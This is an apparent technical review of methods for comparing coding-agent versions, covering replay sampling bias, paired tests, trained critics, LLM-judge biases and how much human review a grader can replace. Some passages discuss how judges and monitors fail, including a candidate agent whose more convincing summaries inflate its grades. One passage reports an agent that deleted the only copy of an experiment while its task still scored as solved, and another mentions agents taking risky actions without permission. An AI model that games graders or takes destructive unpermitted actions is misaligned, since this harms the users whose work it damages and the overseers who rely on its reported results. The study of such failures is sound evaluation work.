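The written reviews are probably more useful than the scores. One weekly comparison revealed a crash caused by two tool calls running at once, which had left little trace in the agent's final answer. The version that crashed scored better on avoidable mistakes overall, so the score alone would have suggested an improvement. But written claims need checking against the numbers. Podivilov and colleagues write that DeepSeek V4 Pro was significantly better than the cheaper Flash version at following instructions, while the full report in their appendix gives a *p*-value of 0.855 for that comparison,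 which is no evidence of a difference.

### Replaying only the sessions that went well

A developer who wants to use accepted work as the standard may replay only accepted sessions. The current agent's recorded success rate on this set is 100% because only accepted sessions were chosen, so no new agent can beat it.

Suppose the current agent and the candidate are equally good. Each succeeds in 90% of easy sessions and 50% of hard ones, and the developer has 500 sessions of each kind. Users accepted the current agent's work in 450 easy sessions and 250 hard ones. If the candidate replays those 700, it should succeed in 405 of the easy sessions and 125 of the hard ones, or 76% overall. It would seem 24 points worse than the current agent, whose recorded success rate on those sessions is 100%. On the 300 rejected sessions, where the current agent's recorded rate is zero, the candidate should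 succeed 57% of the time and would seem far better.

A same-agent replay corrects for this, since the current agent should also succeed in about 530 of the 700 accepted sessions, but some bias remains. Suppose the current agent always fails on scanned invoices and the candidate handles them easily. Users never accept the current agent's work on scanned invoices, so the sample contains no such sessions. It does contain every kind of work the current agent is good at, including any that the candidate does worse.

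The developer also needs rejected sessions and sessions with no clear outcome, either in their real proportions or weighted to match them. A rejected session has no accepted output from the agent to compare with, but the user often said what was wrong, and the project's history may contain the fix that somebody eventually merged.

Cursor's internal benchmark may have a mild form of this bias. According to Jain, its tasks come from committed code, which a tool traces back to the request that produced it. Each task therefore has a real request and a real solution, but the benchmark leaves out requests that led to no committed code. Jain reports that the benchmark's rankings follow live measures of quality more closely than public benchmarks do, but gives no correlation. Cursor also runs live experiments to catch changes that score well with a grader but feel worse to the programmer.

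### A paired comparison

Suppose the developer picks 1,000 sessions without regard to their outcome, replays both agents on all of them, and grades every run pass or fail.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current agent passes** | 820 | 70 |
| **Current agent fails** | 40 | 70 |

The current agent passes 890 sessions and the candidate 860, so the candidate is 3 percentage points worse. The 890 sessions where both pass or both fail don't favour either agent. The evidence is in the other 110. If the agents were equally good, those should split about evenly, and they split 70 to 40. McNemar's test measures how unusual that is:

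*z* = (70 − 40) / √(70 + 40) = 2.9

If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. The standard error of the difference is √(110 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000, or 1.04 points, so the 95% interval is about 1 to 5 points.

A developer who ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 1,000 sessions would calculate

*z* = 0.03 / √(0.89 × 0.11/1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14/1,000) = 2.0

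and an interval of roughly 0.1 to 5.9 points. The estimate is the same, but the evidence looks much weaker. The unpaired test allows for the chance that one agent drew harder sessions, which can't have happened here.

Some of the 110 disagreements will be due to chance, as the unstable runs in AgentLens suggest. Replaying the current agent a second time would show how many. If its two replays gave different results in 80 sessions, most of the 110 could be ordinary variation. The result would still be valid, because chance differences should go each agent's way equally often. Running each agent several times per session and averaging the results would narrow the interval.

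Pairing does not correct for a grader that is biased toward one agent's style. If the tests wrongly failed the candidate's library-based fixes in 30 sessions where the current agent passed, that error alone would explain the whole gap.

### A regression in one group

A candidate can match the current agent's average and still be much worse for some users. Suppose another set of 1,000 sessions includes 800 from firms that write the month first and 200 from firms that write the day first.

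| Users | Sessions | Current agent passes | Candidate passes | Only current passes | Only candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month first | 800 | 712 (89%) | 736 (92%) | 26 | 50 |
| Day first | 200 | 178 (89%) | 154 (77%) | 30 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 890 (89%) | 56 | 56 |

Across all users the disagreements split 56 to 56, so *z* is zero. Among day-first users they split 30 to 6, and *z* is 4.0. The candidate probably now defaults to putting the month first, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms a minority.

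The developer can find this only by dividing the sessions by date order, and sessions can be divided in many other ways, such as by programming language, country or length. Some groups will appear to change by chance, as with the many behaviours compared in the GPT-5.6 card. It helps to choose the important groups before looking at the results, and to check any surprise on fresh sessions. Small groups need extra sessions from the start, because with 20 day-first sessions instead of 200, the same 12-point fall would be only two or three more failures.

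## How is a small critic trained, and what has it been shown to do?

A paired comparison on 1,000 sessions produces 2,000 runs to grade, and few sessions come with a test as convenient as the date parser's. A small critic can grade each run with little compute. Small critics have picked the best of several attempts at a coding task more often than chance would. No public study appears to have tested whether a critic can detect that a new agent is worse than the old one.

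### From mathematics to coding agents

Critics for agents developed from verifiers, which researchers trained around 2021 to choose among answers to math word problems. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) applied the method to coding agents. The verifier received the problem, the agent's trajectory and the resulting code change, and was trained to output YES if the run solved the problem and NO otherwise.

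The paper reports two measures that later studies also use. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves. Best@*k* is the share solved by the attempt the verifier scores highest. The two would be equal with a perfect verifier, but Best@*k* was lower with this one. The verifier and the agent both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, so the verifier was not small.

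*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) also used learned scores to choose the agent's next action as it worked. With GPT-4o as the agent, picking the best of five finished attempts solved 34% of tasks, and scoring individual actions as well raised that to 40%. *MedAgentGym* (2025) trained a verifier for biomedical coding on 2,742 runs by GPT-4.1 mini and 2,939 by the agent it would later grade. A developer testing a new agent seldom has thousands of graded runs from it.

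Wang and colleagues tried to train a critic for OpenHands mainly on real sessions, even though these rarely come with the kind of tests that label every run of a benchmark task.

### How the OpenHands critic learns

The dataset contains 38,241 conversations, split into about 152,000 segments. Only 4% of the segments had a label for code survival (the share of the agent's lines kept in the merged change), and only 6% had a label for whether the change was merged.

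To use the rest, Wang and colleagues gave every segment a second set of labels covering 24 features of the interaction. Two large models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, proposed features by looking for patterns that separated successful sessions from unsuccessful ones, and experts then merged, split and reworded the proposals. Thirteen features describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine concern the user's next message, including its general mood and whether the user corrects the agent or asks it to undo something. The last two record infrastructure failures.

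The researchers then had o3 label the features in each segment, using the trajectory and the user's next message, if there was one. They withheld the merge and survival results so that the labels couldn't simply repeat the outcome.

On SWE-bench, these features were clearly related to failure. Runs with an incomplete implementation or too little testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than runs without that fault. In real sessions, the same two faults made a difference of about one point, while sessions with requests to undo work succeeded 13 points less often. The success rate was 6 points higher when the agent repeated failed actions and 5 points higher when it took risky actions without permission. These faults probably didn't improve the code, but they may be more common in the kinds of sessions whose code people keep.

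The critic started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues added outputs for success and for the features. They trained the feature outputs on every segment, but the success output only on segments with a known outcome. They hoped that learning to recognise features such as skipped tests or misunderstood requests would help the critic predict success even though most segments had no known outcome. They also added 4,238 benchmark runs from SWE-Gym to the training data.

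The researchers tried three ways of training the critic on survival. The strict rule counts only a score of 1 as success, so a segment with a score of 0.75 is a failure. The rounding rule counts any score of 0.5 or higher as success, so the same segment is a success. The third method trains the critic to predict the score itself, in this case 0.75.

The critic can read 64,000 tokens at a time. The software cuts off the beginning of any longer segment to keep the latest events. Segments averaged 38,000 tokens, but a tenth were longer than 69,000, so the critic may have to grade more than one segment in ten without seeing what the user asked for.

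### Predicting the outcome of real work

Wang and colleagues tested the critic on 1,547 held-out real segments, 1,083 of which had survival labels. The table also gives the critic's results for choosing among eight attempts at a SWE-bench task.

| What the critic learned to predict | AUC on real segments | Success of its choice from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark outcomes only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
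| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and features, strict rule | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival and features, rounding rule | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival and features, predicted score | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

A critic trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing when it graded real work, so a critic that a developer trains on public benchmarks may well fail to grade private sessions reliably.

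Training on real sessions helped, but the benefit depended heavily on the outcome being predicted and the rule used. Adding the features lowered the AUC for merging from 0.64 to 0.58. It raised the AUC for survival from 0.65 to 0.69 under the strict rule but lowered it to near chance under the other two. With 1,083 test segments, the sampling error on an AUC of 0.69 is only about 0.03 either way, too small to explain a drop to 0.54. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much of the gap the rule causes. The 0.69 is the best result from several versions, so a developer who uses the same method elsewhere should expect a lower AUC.

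Wang and colleagues argue that survival is a better training target than merging, citing AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging. Without the features, however, the AUCs are 0.65 and 0.64, so the survival label alone made almost no difference. The two AUCs in each comparison also measure how well a critic predicts different outcomes.

Even the best version is a lenient pass-or-fail grader. It passed 87% of the successful segments, but only 60% of the segments it passed were successful, compared with about 54% if it had passed everything. It must therefore have passed roughly two-thirds of the failed segments.

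The critic reproduced the feature labels more reliably, with an average AUC of 0.78. It did best on repeated failed actions (0.94), followed by insufficient testing (0.81), and was weaker on misused tools (0.66). These scores measure agreement with o3's labels, which may be wrong. The features could still be useful in a replay. For example, if the critic flags insufficient testing twice as often in the candidate's sessions as in the current agent's, the developer can look for that fault in the transcripts.

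The critic's clearest advantage is speed. It predicted the features in an average of 1.1 seconds per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3, though the researchers timed only ten segments. At those speeds, grading 100,000 replays one after another would take about 31 hours with the critic and 20 days with o3.

### Choosing the best attempt

For the selection test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. On most tasks, the eight attempts either all passed or all failed, so it made no difference which one was chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore report results for the 148 tasks with mixed outcomes. On these, the attempt that the best critic scored highest passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a randomly chosen attempt. Averaged over all 500 tasks, the gain falls from 15.9 percentage points to just under five.

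The features mattered much more for selection than for predicting real outcomes. Adding them to the merge-trained critic raised its selection score from 57.1% to 72.1% but lowered its AUC on real work. A developer therefore can't assume that the critic with the best AUC will also be best at other tasks.

The researchers also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection, using an average of 1.35 attempts. This gain is hard to interpret because it is larger than the gain from comparing all eight attempts. By the same calculation, the benchmark-only critic also gains 12.9 points, even though it did worse than chance when choosing among eight attempts. Part of the apparent gain may come from the baseline.

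Another problem appears when the results for the two Claude models are separated. The figures are percentage-point gains over random choice on tasks with mixed outcomes.

| Critic | Four Sonnet attempts | Four Opus attempts | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark outcomes only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival and features, strict rule | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
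| Survival and features, rounding rule | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival and features, predicted score | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the features help a critic transfer between models. The strict version's results support this, since it is the only version with clear gains on both models. But those gains are small, and the large gain appears only when the attempts are pooled. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, because the strict version gained 14.8 points even when choosing from only four pooled attempts.

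The critic in the last row did slightly better than chance within each model and much worse when it had to choose between models. It probably gave generally higher scores to the model that was weaker on these tasks. Much of the strict version's 15.9 points may come from a preference that happened to favour the stronger model. The figures can't prove this because the three columns cover different sets of tasks. If this explanation is right, a critic can rank each agent's own attempts correctly and still be badly wrong about which agent is better.

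Other small graders have also done well at selection. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout on runs in which people had checked each step and marked the first mistake. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier can look accurate by approving everything. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded Scout on failed runs with

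*r* = 0.7 · *R*<sub>correct</sub> · *R*<sub>incorrect</sub> + 0.3 · **1**[correct verdict on the whole run]

where the two *R* terms are the shares of correct and incorrect steps that Scout labelled properly. Approving every step makes *R*<sub>incorrect</sub> zero, and the first term disappears.

The attempts Scout chose solved 90.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% in a single attempt, and the attempts chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, solved 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices solved 78.0%, only slightly more than the 76.8% that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved in one attempt. Scout also raised success on biology tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%, although its training included no science. Rahman and colleagues had human labels for every step in the coding and command-line runs, which few developers could afford for their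 own sessions.

### Detecting a regression between two agents

When a critic chooses among one agent's attempts, it does no harm if all the scores are a little too high. In a comparison of two agents, the same error can decide the result. Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p*, and the critic passes a share *s* of its successes and a share *f* of its failures. The pass rate that the developer sees is

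*f* + (*s* − *f*) · *p*

If the critic passes the same share of successes (*s*) and the same share of failures (*f*) for both agents, it only shrinks the true gap between them, multiplying it by *s* − *f*. If *f* differs, the critic can make the worse agent look better. For example, say the current agent succeeds 80% of the time and the candidate 76%, and the critic passes 90% of either agent's successes. It passes 30% of the current agent's failures but 50% of the candidate's, because the candidate writes more convincing summaries. The pass rates are then about 78% for the current agent and 80% for the candidate, so the candidate appears two points better when it is actually four points worse.

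The closest published test of this problem used prompted LLM judges rather than small trained critics. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three judges grade 35 SWE-bench agents. The judges ranked the agents in broadly the right order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.71–0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement). They did much worse on 20 comparisons between versions. For each judge and pair of versions, the researchers calculated

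*e* = judged gap − (*s* − *f*) · true gap

using one value of *s* − *f* for all of a judge's comparisons. If the judge treats both versions alike, *e* should be zero apart from chance. It was significantly different from zero in 32 of the 60 cases, compared with about 1% in a simulation of a judge that did treat them alike.

The judges' median values of *s* − *f* on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38. With values that low, a real regression of five points would appear as a gap of one or two points, even without any bias. A release decision often depends on differences of about that size.

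Longer runs are one likely source of bias. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% among the longest. A candidate that works more thoroughly could therefore look less successful just because its runs are longer. Correcting each agent's judged success rate with error rates measured on the other agents still left estimates that ranged from 19 points too low to 10 points too high.

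More accurate grades don't necessarily give a more accurate comparison between two agents. Suppose one critic scores both the current agent and the candidate 10 points too high, while another scores the current agent correctly and the candidate 6 points too high. The second critic is more accurate overall, but only the first gets the difference between the agents right. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) found that this can happen with web agents, and that a ranking can stay the same while the size of the lead changes substantially. A developer should therefore check the critic's estimate of the difference as well as its individual grades. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sets out a similar check across 24 agents, measuring how well judges preserve the ranking and how far off their estimate of each agent's success rate is.

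A small trained model has helped compare agent versions, but with live users rather than replayed sessions. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues gave OpenHands users different versions of the agent at random. Users rated only about 5% of sessions. The researchers trained a model on 15 features to predict the missing ratings, then used the real ratings to correct the model's average error for each version. With real ratings alone, the estimated advantage of Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from −4% to 12%. With predictions added, it ranged from 2% to 8%.

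That improvement is surprisingly large. Intervals narrowed by 39.5% on average, but the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings, which under the standard formula should narrow an interval by at most about 4%. One possible cause is that the model had trained on some of the ratings later used to correct it, which would make its errors look too small. The method would be harder to apply to a replay, because the most informative features were the mood of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed its code to the repository. A replay has no such messages, and any push goes only to a copy.

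### What changes in a replay

The missing user reply affects the OpenHands critic less directly. A segment ends when the agent declares its work finished, so the critic can score a replay without knowing what the user would have said. Wang and colleagues also have a shorter labelling prompt for segments with no reply. But without a reply, the nine features based on the user's reaction are unavailable. One of these, requests to undo work, had the strongest link with failure in real sessions.

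The candidate itself is a bigger change, because it may write and work unlike any agent in the training data. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) measured the effect of changing the agent with Precog-RM, a tiny network that takes numerical summaries of an agent's actions and their results as input. To grade a new run, it needs a few successful and a few failed runs of the same task. It averages each group into a prototype and predicts success or failure based on which prototype is closer to the new run.

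Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on runs by one model and tested it on new tasks. Its average AUC was 0.86 on runs by the same model and 0.80 on runs by two other models. When they trained it on runs by two of the models, its average AUC on the unseen third rose to 0.84. A developer could train a critic on runs by several earlier agents, rather than the current one alone, to reduce the drop in AUC on an unfamiliar agent.

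These AUCs are much higher than the OpenHands critic's, but the test was easier. The researchers used benchmark tasks and discarded any that the agent always passed or always failed. They also gave Precog-RM labelled runs for each task, usually four successes and four failures. The date-parser session happened once, so a developer would have to run it repeatedly and grade the results by other means before using Precog-RM. The study also didn't test whether the network could identify which of two agents succeeds more often.

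A critic trained to predict success may also miss harm the agent does while working on a task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the task was still scored as solved on the benchmark. The OpenHands critic has a separate output for risky actions, with an AUC of 0.82, and a developer should check it even when the overall score is high.

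Before using a critic on replays, the developer can have people or reliable tests grade a sample of runs by both agents, then calculate *s* and *f* separately for each agent. If the critic passes 30% of the current agent's failures and 50% of the candidate's, its scores can't be relied on to decide the release without a correction. The sample should include long runs and runs with many simulated tool results, since either could affect the two agents differently.

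### Critics that advise a working agent

Some recent papers use "critic" to mean a model that helps an agent while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise coding agents every 5 or 10 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the training examples by reading unfinished runs, identifying the agent's main errors and suggesting a better direction. The researchers told it not to supply commands or code.

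After training on these examples, the small critic's advice was still often too vague. Only 29% of it was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Opus's. The researchers then had the 4-billion-parameter critic write ten pieces of advice at each point, had Opus pick the best and worst, and trained the critic to favour the best over the worst.

The trained critics raised the success rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. For some agents, the critic helped only after training. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained version raised it to 34.8%. A critic trained only on runs by one agent, CWM-32B, also improved the success rates of two Qwen agents by 3.6 and 2.6 points.

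All six agents were weak by current standards, solving between 3% and 22% of tasks on their own. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most. It submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs without the critic and 83% with it, so much of the benefit may have come from getting it to finish. The critic setup also included reminders that the step limit was approaching. Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two advice intervals for each agent, which probably overstates the gains slightly.

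In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scores several possible next actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. In the date-parser session, the model might give a higher score to asking about date order than to editing the parser immediately. The system scores actions only at selected steps because scoring every step takes a lot of compute.

Critics of this kind change the run, so they are part of the agent under test. A developer who plans to ship one has to include it in the replay and use a separate grader for the result. Success as an adviser is also weak evidence that a critic can grade finished work, because an agent can ignore a bad suggestion and still fix the date parser, while a wrong grade directly affects the comparison between the two agents.

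## How much human review can a critic replace?

A developer who replays 100,000 sessions can have a critic grade them all, while people may have time to read only 1,000. The amount of human reading the critic saves depends on how often it is wrong. Even the OpenHands critic from the previous section that best predicted which code survives would save very little.

### From precision and recall to a missed regression

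Wang and colleagues report results for that critic on real segments, 54% of which succeeded. The critic passed 87% of the successes, and 60% of the segments it passed had succeeded. These figures are enough to fill in a table for 1,000 segments.

| | Critic passes | Critic fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful** | 470 | 70 | 540 |
| **Unsuccessful** | 313 | 147 | 460 |
| **Total** | 783 | 217 | 1,000 |

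The critic passes 313 of the 460 failures, so in the previous section's notation, the share of failures it passes, *f*, is 0.68. Because the published figures are rounded, *f* could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.71. The share of successes it passes, *s*, is 0.87.

The difference between them, 0.19, is the fraction of a real change that shows up in the critic's pass rate. If the candidate succeeds 49% of the time and the current agent 54%, the pass rate falls by only about one point, from 78.3% to 77.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 30,000 replays of each agent, compared with about 1,600 with a perfect grader. Pairing the sessions would reduce both numbers. Replaying 30,000 coding sessions would take a lot of compute, even though running the critic takes little.

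### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows *s* and *f*, they can work back from the observed pass rate *a* to the true success rate *p*:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the current agent this gives (0.783 − 0.68) / 0.19, or 54%, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978, to LLM judges. It also shows that a raw pass rate is too high when the true success rate is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when it is above. For the OpenHands critic that threshold is about 84%, so its raw pass rate is too high for any agent whose true success rate is lower than that.

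The developer has to estimate *s* and *f* from runs that people have graded, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With *N* replays, and human grades for *m*<sub>1</sub> successes and *m*<sub>0</sub> failures, it is

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*s* − *f*)²

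The final division widens the uncertainty in the corrected success rate. Suppose people grade 1,000 runs, 540 of them successes, and the critic grades 100,000. The corrected success rate then has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 13 points. Averaging the 1,000 human grades alone would give an interval of about plus or minus 3 points.

The correction works far better with a grader that rarely passes failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used it for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two comments on a paper made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs, about the same as the OpenHands critic's recall, but wrongly matched only 3.2% of the others. The correction changed the raw match rate by less than one point when that rate was around 20%. It changes low rates more, such as those for rare misbehaviour,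 because false matches make up a larger share of them. With the same error rates, the formula turns a raw 5% into about 2%.

All of this assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for the runs people graded and the runs under test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested one kind of mismatch, in which the share of successes differed between the two sets. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while a rival method that calibrates continuous scores was off by as much as 14. So a developer can measure *s* and *f* on a set with more failures than usual, provided the critic's error rates on successes and on failures are the same in both sets.

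A new agent can easily break that condition, for example by writing more convincing summaries. Suppose the candidate succeeds 49% of the time, but the critic passes 71% of its failures instead of 68%. Its pass rate is then 78.8%. Correcting this with the critic's error rates on the current agent gives (0.788 − 0.68) / 0.19, or 57%. The candidate appears 3 points better than the current agent when it is 5 points worse. Dividing by 0.19 multiplies the effect of any change in the critic's error rates by about five, so with a weak critic the corrected rate can be more misleading than the raw pass rate.

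The critic's error rates can also vary across one agent's sessions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that estimates these rates separately for different parts of the test set. A developer could do this for short and long sessions, but each group would need its own human grades.

### Prediction-powered inference

A safer method has people grade a random sample of the candidate's own runs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction over a large set of cases, then use a small set with known answers to measure how far off the predictions are on average. For a replay, write *c* for the critic's score and *y* for the human grade, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With *N* unreviewed runs and *n* reviewed ones, the estimated success rate is

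(1/*N*) Σ *c<sub>i</sub>* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y<sub>j</sub>* − *c<sub>j</sub>*)

where the first sum covers the unreviewed runs and the second the reviewed ones. Suppose the critic passes 79% of 100,000 unreviewed runs. In a random sample of 1,000 others, it passes 780 and people pass 520, so the average gap is −26 points and the estimate is 79 − 26, or 53%. The human grades alone would give 52%. The method adds a point because the critic passed slightly fewer runs in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder.

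The variance is

σ²<sub>*c*</sub>/*N* + σ²<sub>*y*−*c*</sub>/*n*

With many replays, the first term almost disappears. The second depends on how much the gap between the critic's grade and the human score varies from run to run. A critic that is too generous by the same amount on every run does no harm, because that amount can be measured on the reviewed sample and subtracted. The method doesn't assume the critic is accurate, but it does require that the reviewed and unreviewed runs come from the same population and that the critic was not trained on either set.

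For the OpenHands critic, the gap between grade and score varies more than the grades do. This plain version of the method would therefore be worse than ignoring the critic: 1,000 human grades would do the work of about 770. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a weighted version that avoids this by taking only part of the critic's adjustment:

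(human average) + λ · (critic's average on the unreviewed runs − critic's average on the reviewed runs)

The best λ depends on how closely the critic's scores follow the human grades. For this critic it is about 0.28, so the one-point adjustment in the example shrinks to 0.28 points and the estimate is 52.3%.

With the best weight and many unreviewed runs, human grades become more valuable by a factor of

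1 / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the critic's score and the human grade. For a pass-or-fail critic,

*r* = (*s* − *f*) · √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))]

For the OpenHands critic, *r* is about 0.23, which makes the factor 1.055, so 1,000 human grades combined with the critic are as informative as about 1,055 without it. A developer who needed 1,560 human grades per agent to detect a five-point regression would need about 1,480 with the critic.

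The critic's numerical score contains more information than its pass-or-fail verdict, but the improvement is small for a critic this weak. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, this critic's AUC of 0.69 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.33 between score and outcome. Combining 1,000 human grades with the critic's scores would then be as informative as about 1,120 human grades alone. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also found that continuous scores need fewer human labels than pass-or-fail verdicts.

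*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two methods of this kind on four collections of fairly short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels did alone. Grading a coding session is probably harder than classifying a short text.

To compare two agents, the developer needs human grades for both. If people grade both agents' runs on the same randomly chosen sessions, the method can replace *y* with the difference between the two human grades and *c* with the difference between the two critic scores. This removes the critic's average bias towards either agent, which the older correction cannot do with error rates from only one agent.

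### When a judge can at most halve the labels

A better critic would save more work, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving is limited. Their first result covers every unbiased method that has a random sample of runs graded by both people and the critic, plus further runs graded by the critic alone. If the grades are pass or fail and the method uses no other information about the runs, it can't beat the weighted estimate above, so it can't raise the saving beyond 1 / (1 − *r*²).

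Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. Let *b* be the model's true success rate and *A* the share of its runs that the judge grades correctly. If

0.5 ≤ *A* ≤ *b*

then *r*² is at most one half, and human grades become at most twice as valuable. The developer still needs at least half as many as before, however many runs the judge grades.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. At best, the judge fails all 100 bad runs and also 100 good ones, so half of the runs it fails are good. The squared correlation between its grades and human grades (*r*²) is then 0.44, and adding its grades makes 1,000 human grades as informative as 1,800.

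Even a very accurate monitor can replace only a limited amount of human review. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs, a monitor might catch 90% of those cases and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It would be right about 98.9% of runs, slightly less than the 99% it would get by approving every run. With this monitor, 1,000 human labels would estimate the rate of misbehaviour about as precisely as 1,730 labels without it.

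The condition *A* ≤ *b* compares success at two different tasks, grading and doing, so it is most informative about the judge's ability when the two are about equally hard. Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible when checking is much easier than doing, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Running a good test on the date parser is much easier than repairing it, but the OpenHands critic only reads the session without running anything.

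That critic grades about 62% of segments correctly, and 54% of all segments were successful, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The extended version would allow a factor of up to 2.4, but the actual factor is 1.055 because the critic's correlation is weak.

In experiments on question answering and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that model judges cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The one slight exception came when the researchers used the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Earlier studies they cite rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but better judges would change the conclusion only if they improved faster than the agents they grade, and a candidate for release is often the best model its developer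 has.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two agents wrongly. A judge that is right 90% of the time could, at worst, make one agent look 10 points too good and another 10 points too bad, so the ranking is certain to be right only if the agents' true scores differ by more than 20 points. In one demonstration, GPT-4 answered 84% of a set of exam questions correctly, and its answers were used to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models that corrected more and more of Claude's mistakes. The grades ranked them in reverse order of accuracy. A model that correctly answers more of the questions GPT-4 gets wrong disagrees with GPT-4 more often, so it scores lower. A critic trained on an old agent's sessions could penalise a better candidate in the same way.

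### Unclear cases, style and length

A judge can have high average accuracy and still do very poorly on the cases where people most want help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether responses were accurate. With a basic prompt, they were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous cases. Ambiguous cases were roughly 8% of the total but produced 88% of the errors, most of which were too lenient. Adding long examples to the prompt reduced the share of all errors that were too lenient from 81% to 52%, but raised the total number of errors from 406 to 475.

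A newer model wasn't a better judge of the ambiguous cases. Claude Sonnet 5 got 57% of them right at its default setting, and 88% of its errors were lenient. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 70% right, and its errors were more evenly split between lenient and harsh. The gap in accuracy is uncertain because each model judged only about 140 ambiguous cases, but developers shouldn't assume a newer judge will be stricter.

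Direct comparisons between LLM judges and experts on long agent sessions are scarce. For example, Wang and colleagues didn't have people verify the labels that o3 supplied for training the OpenHands critic. The model marked about 40% of test segments as ignoring an instruction, yet in real sessions those segments succeeded only about one point less often than the rest. Either many of the labels were wrong, or ignoring an instruction often doesn't affect whether the code survives.

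The way an answer is written also affects how judges grade it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges on 400 comparisons of chatbot answers. Their style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while their bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04. Three judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. If a candidate writes longer reports than the current agent, changing the judge could therefore change the winner.

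Small trained graders have similar faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is trained to score answers much as a critic scores sessions, remained highly susceptible to several biases.

Developers can reduce a bias once they know about it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) had judges criticise their own first verdict for a named bias and then grade again. On a test of bias towards wordy answers, this raised the accuracy of one open model, Gemma 4 26B, from 76.4% to 91.6%. The model was still wrong in about one case in 12, and someone has to name the bias first. Human review of a random sample measures the combined effect of every bias, including those nobody has thought of.

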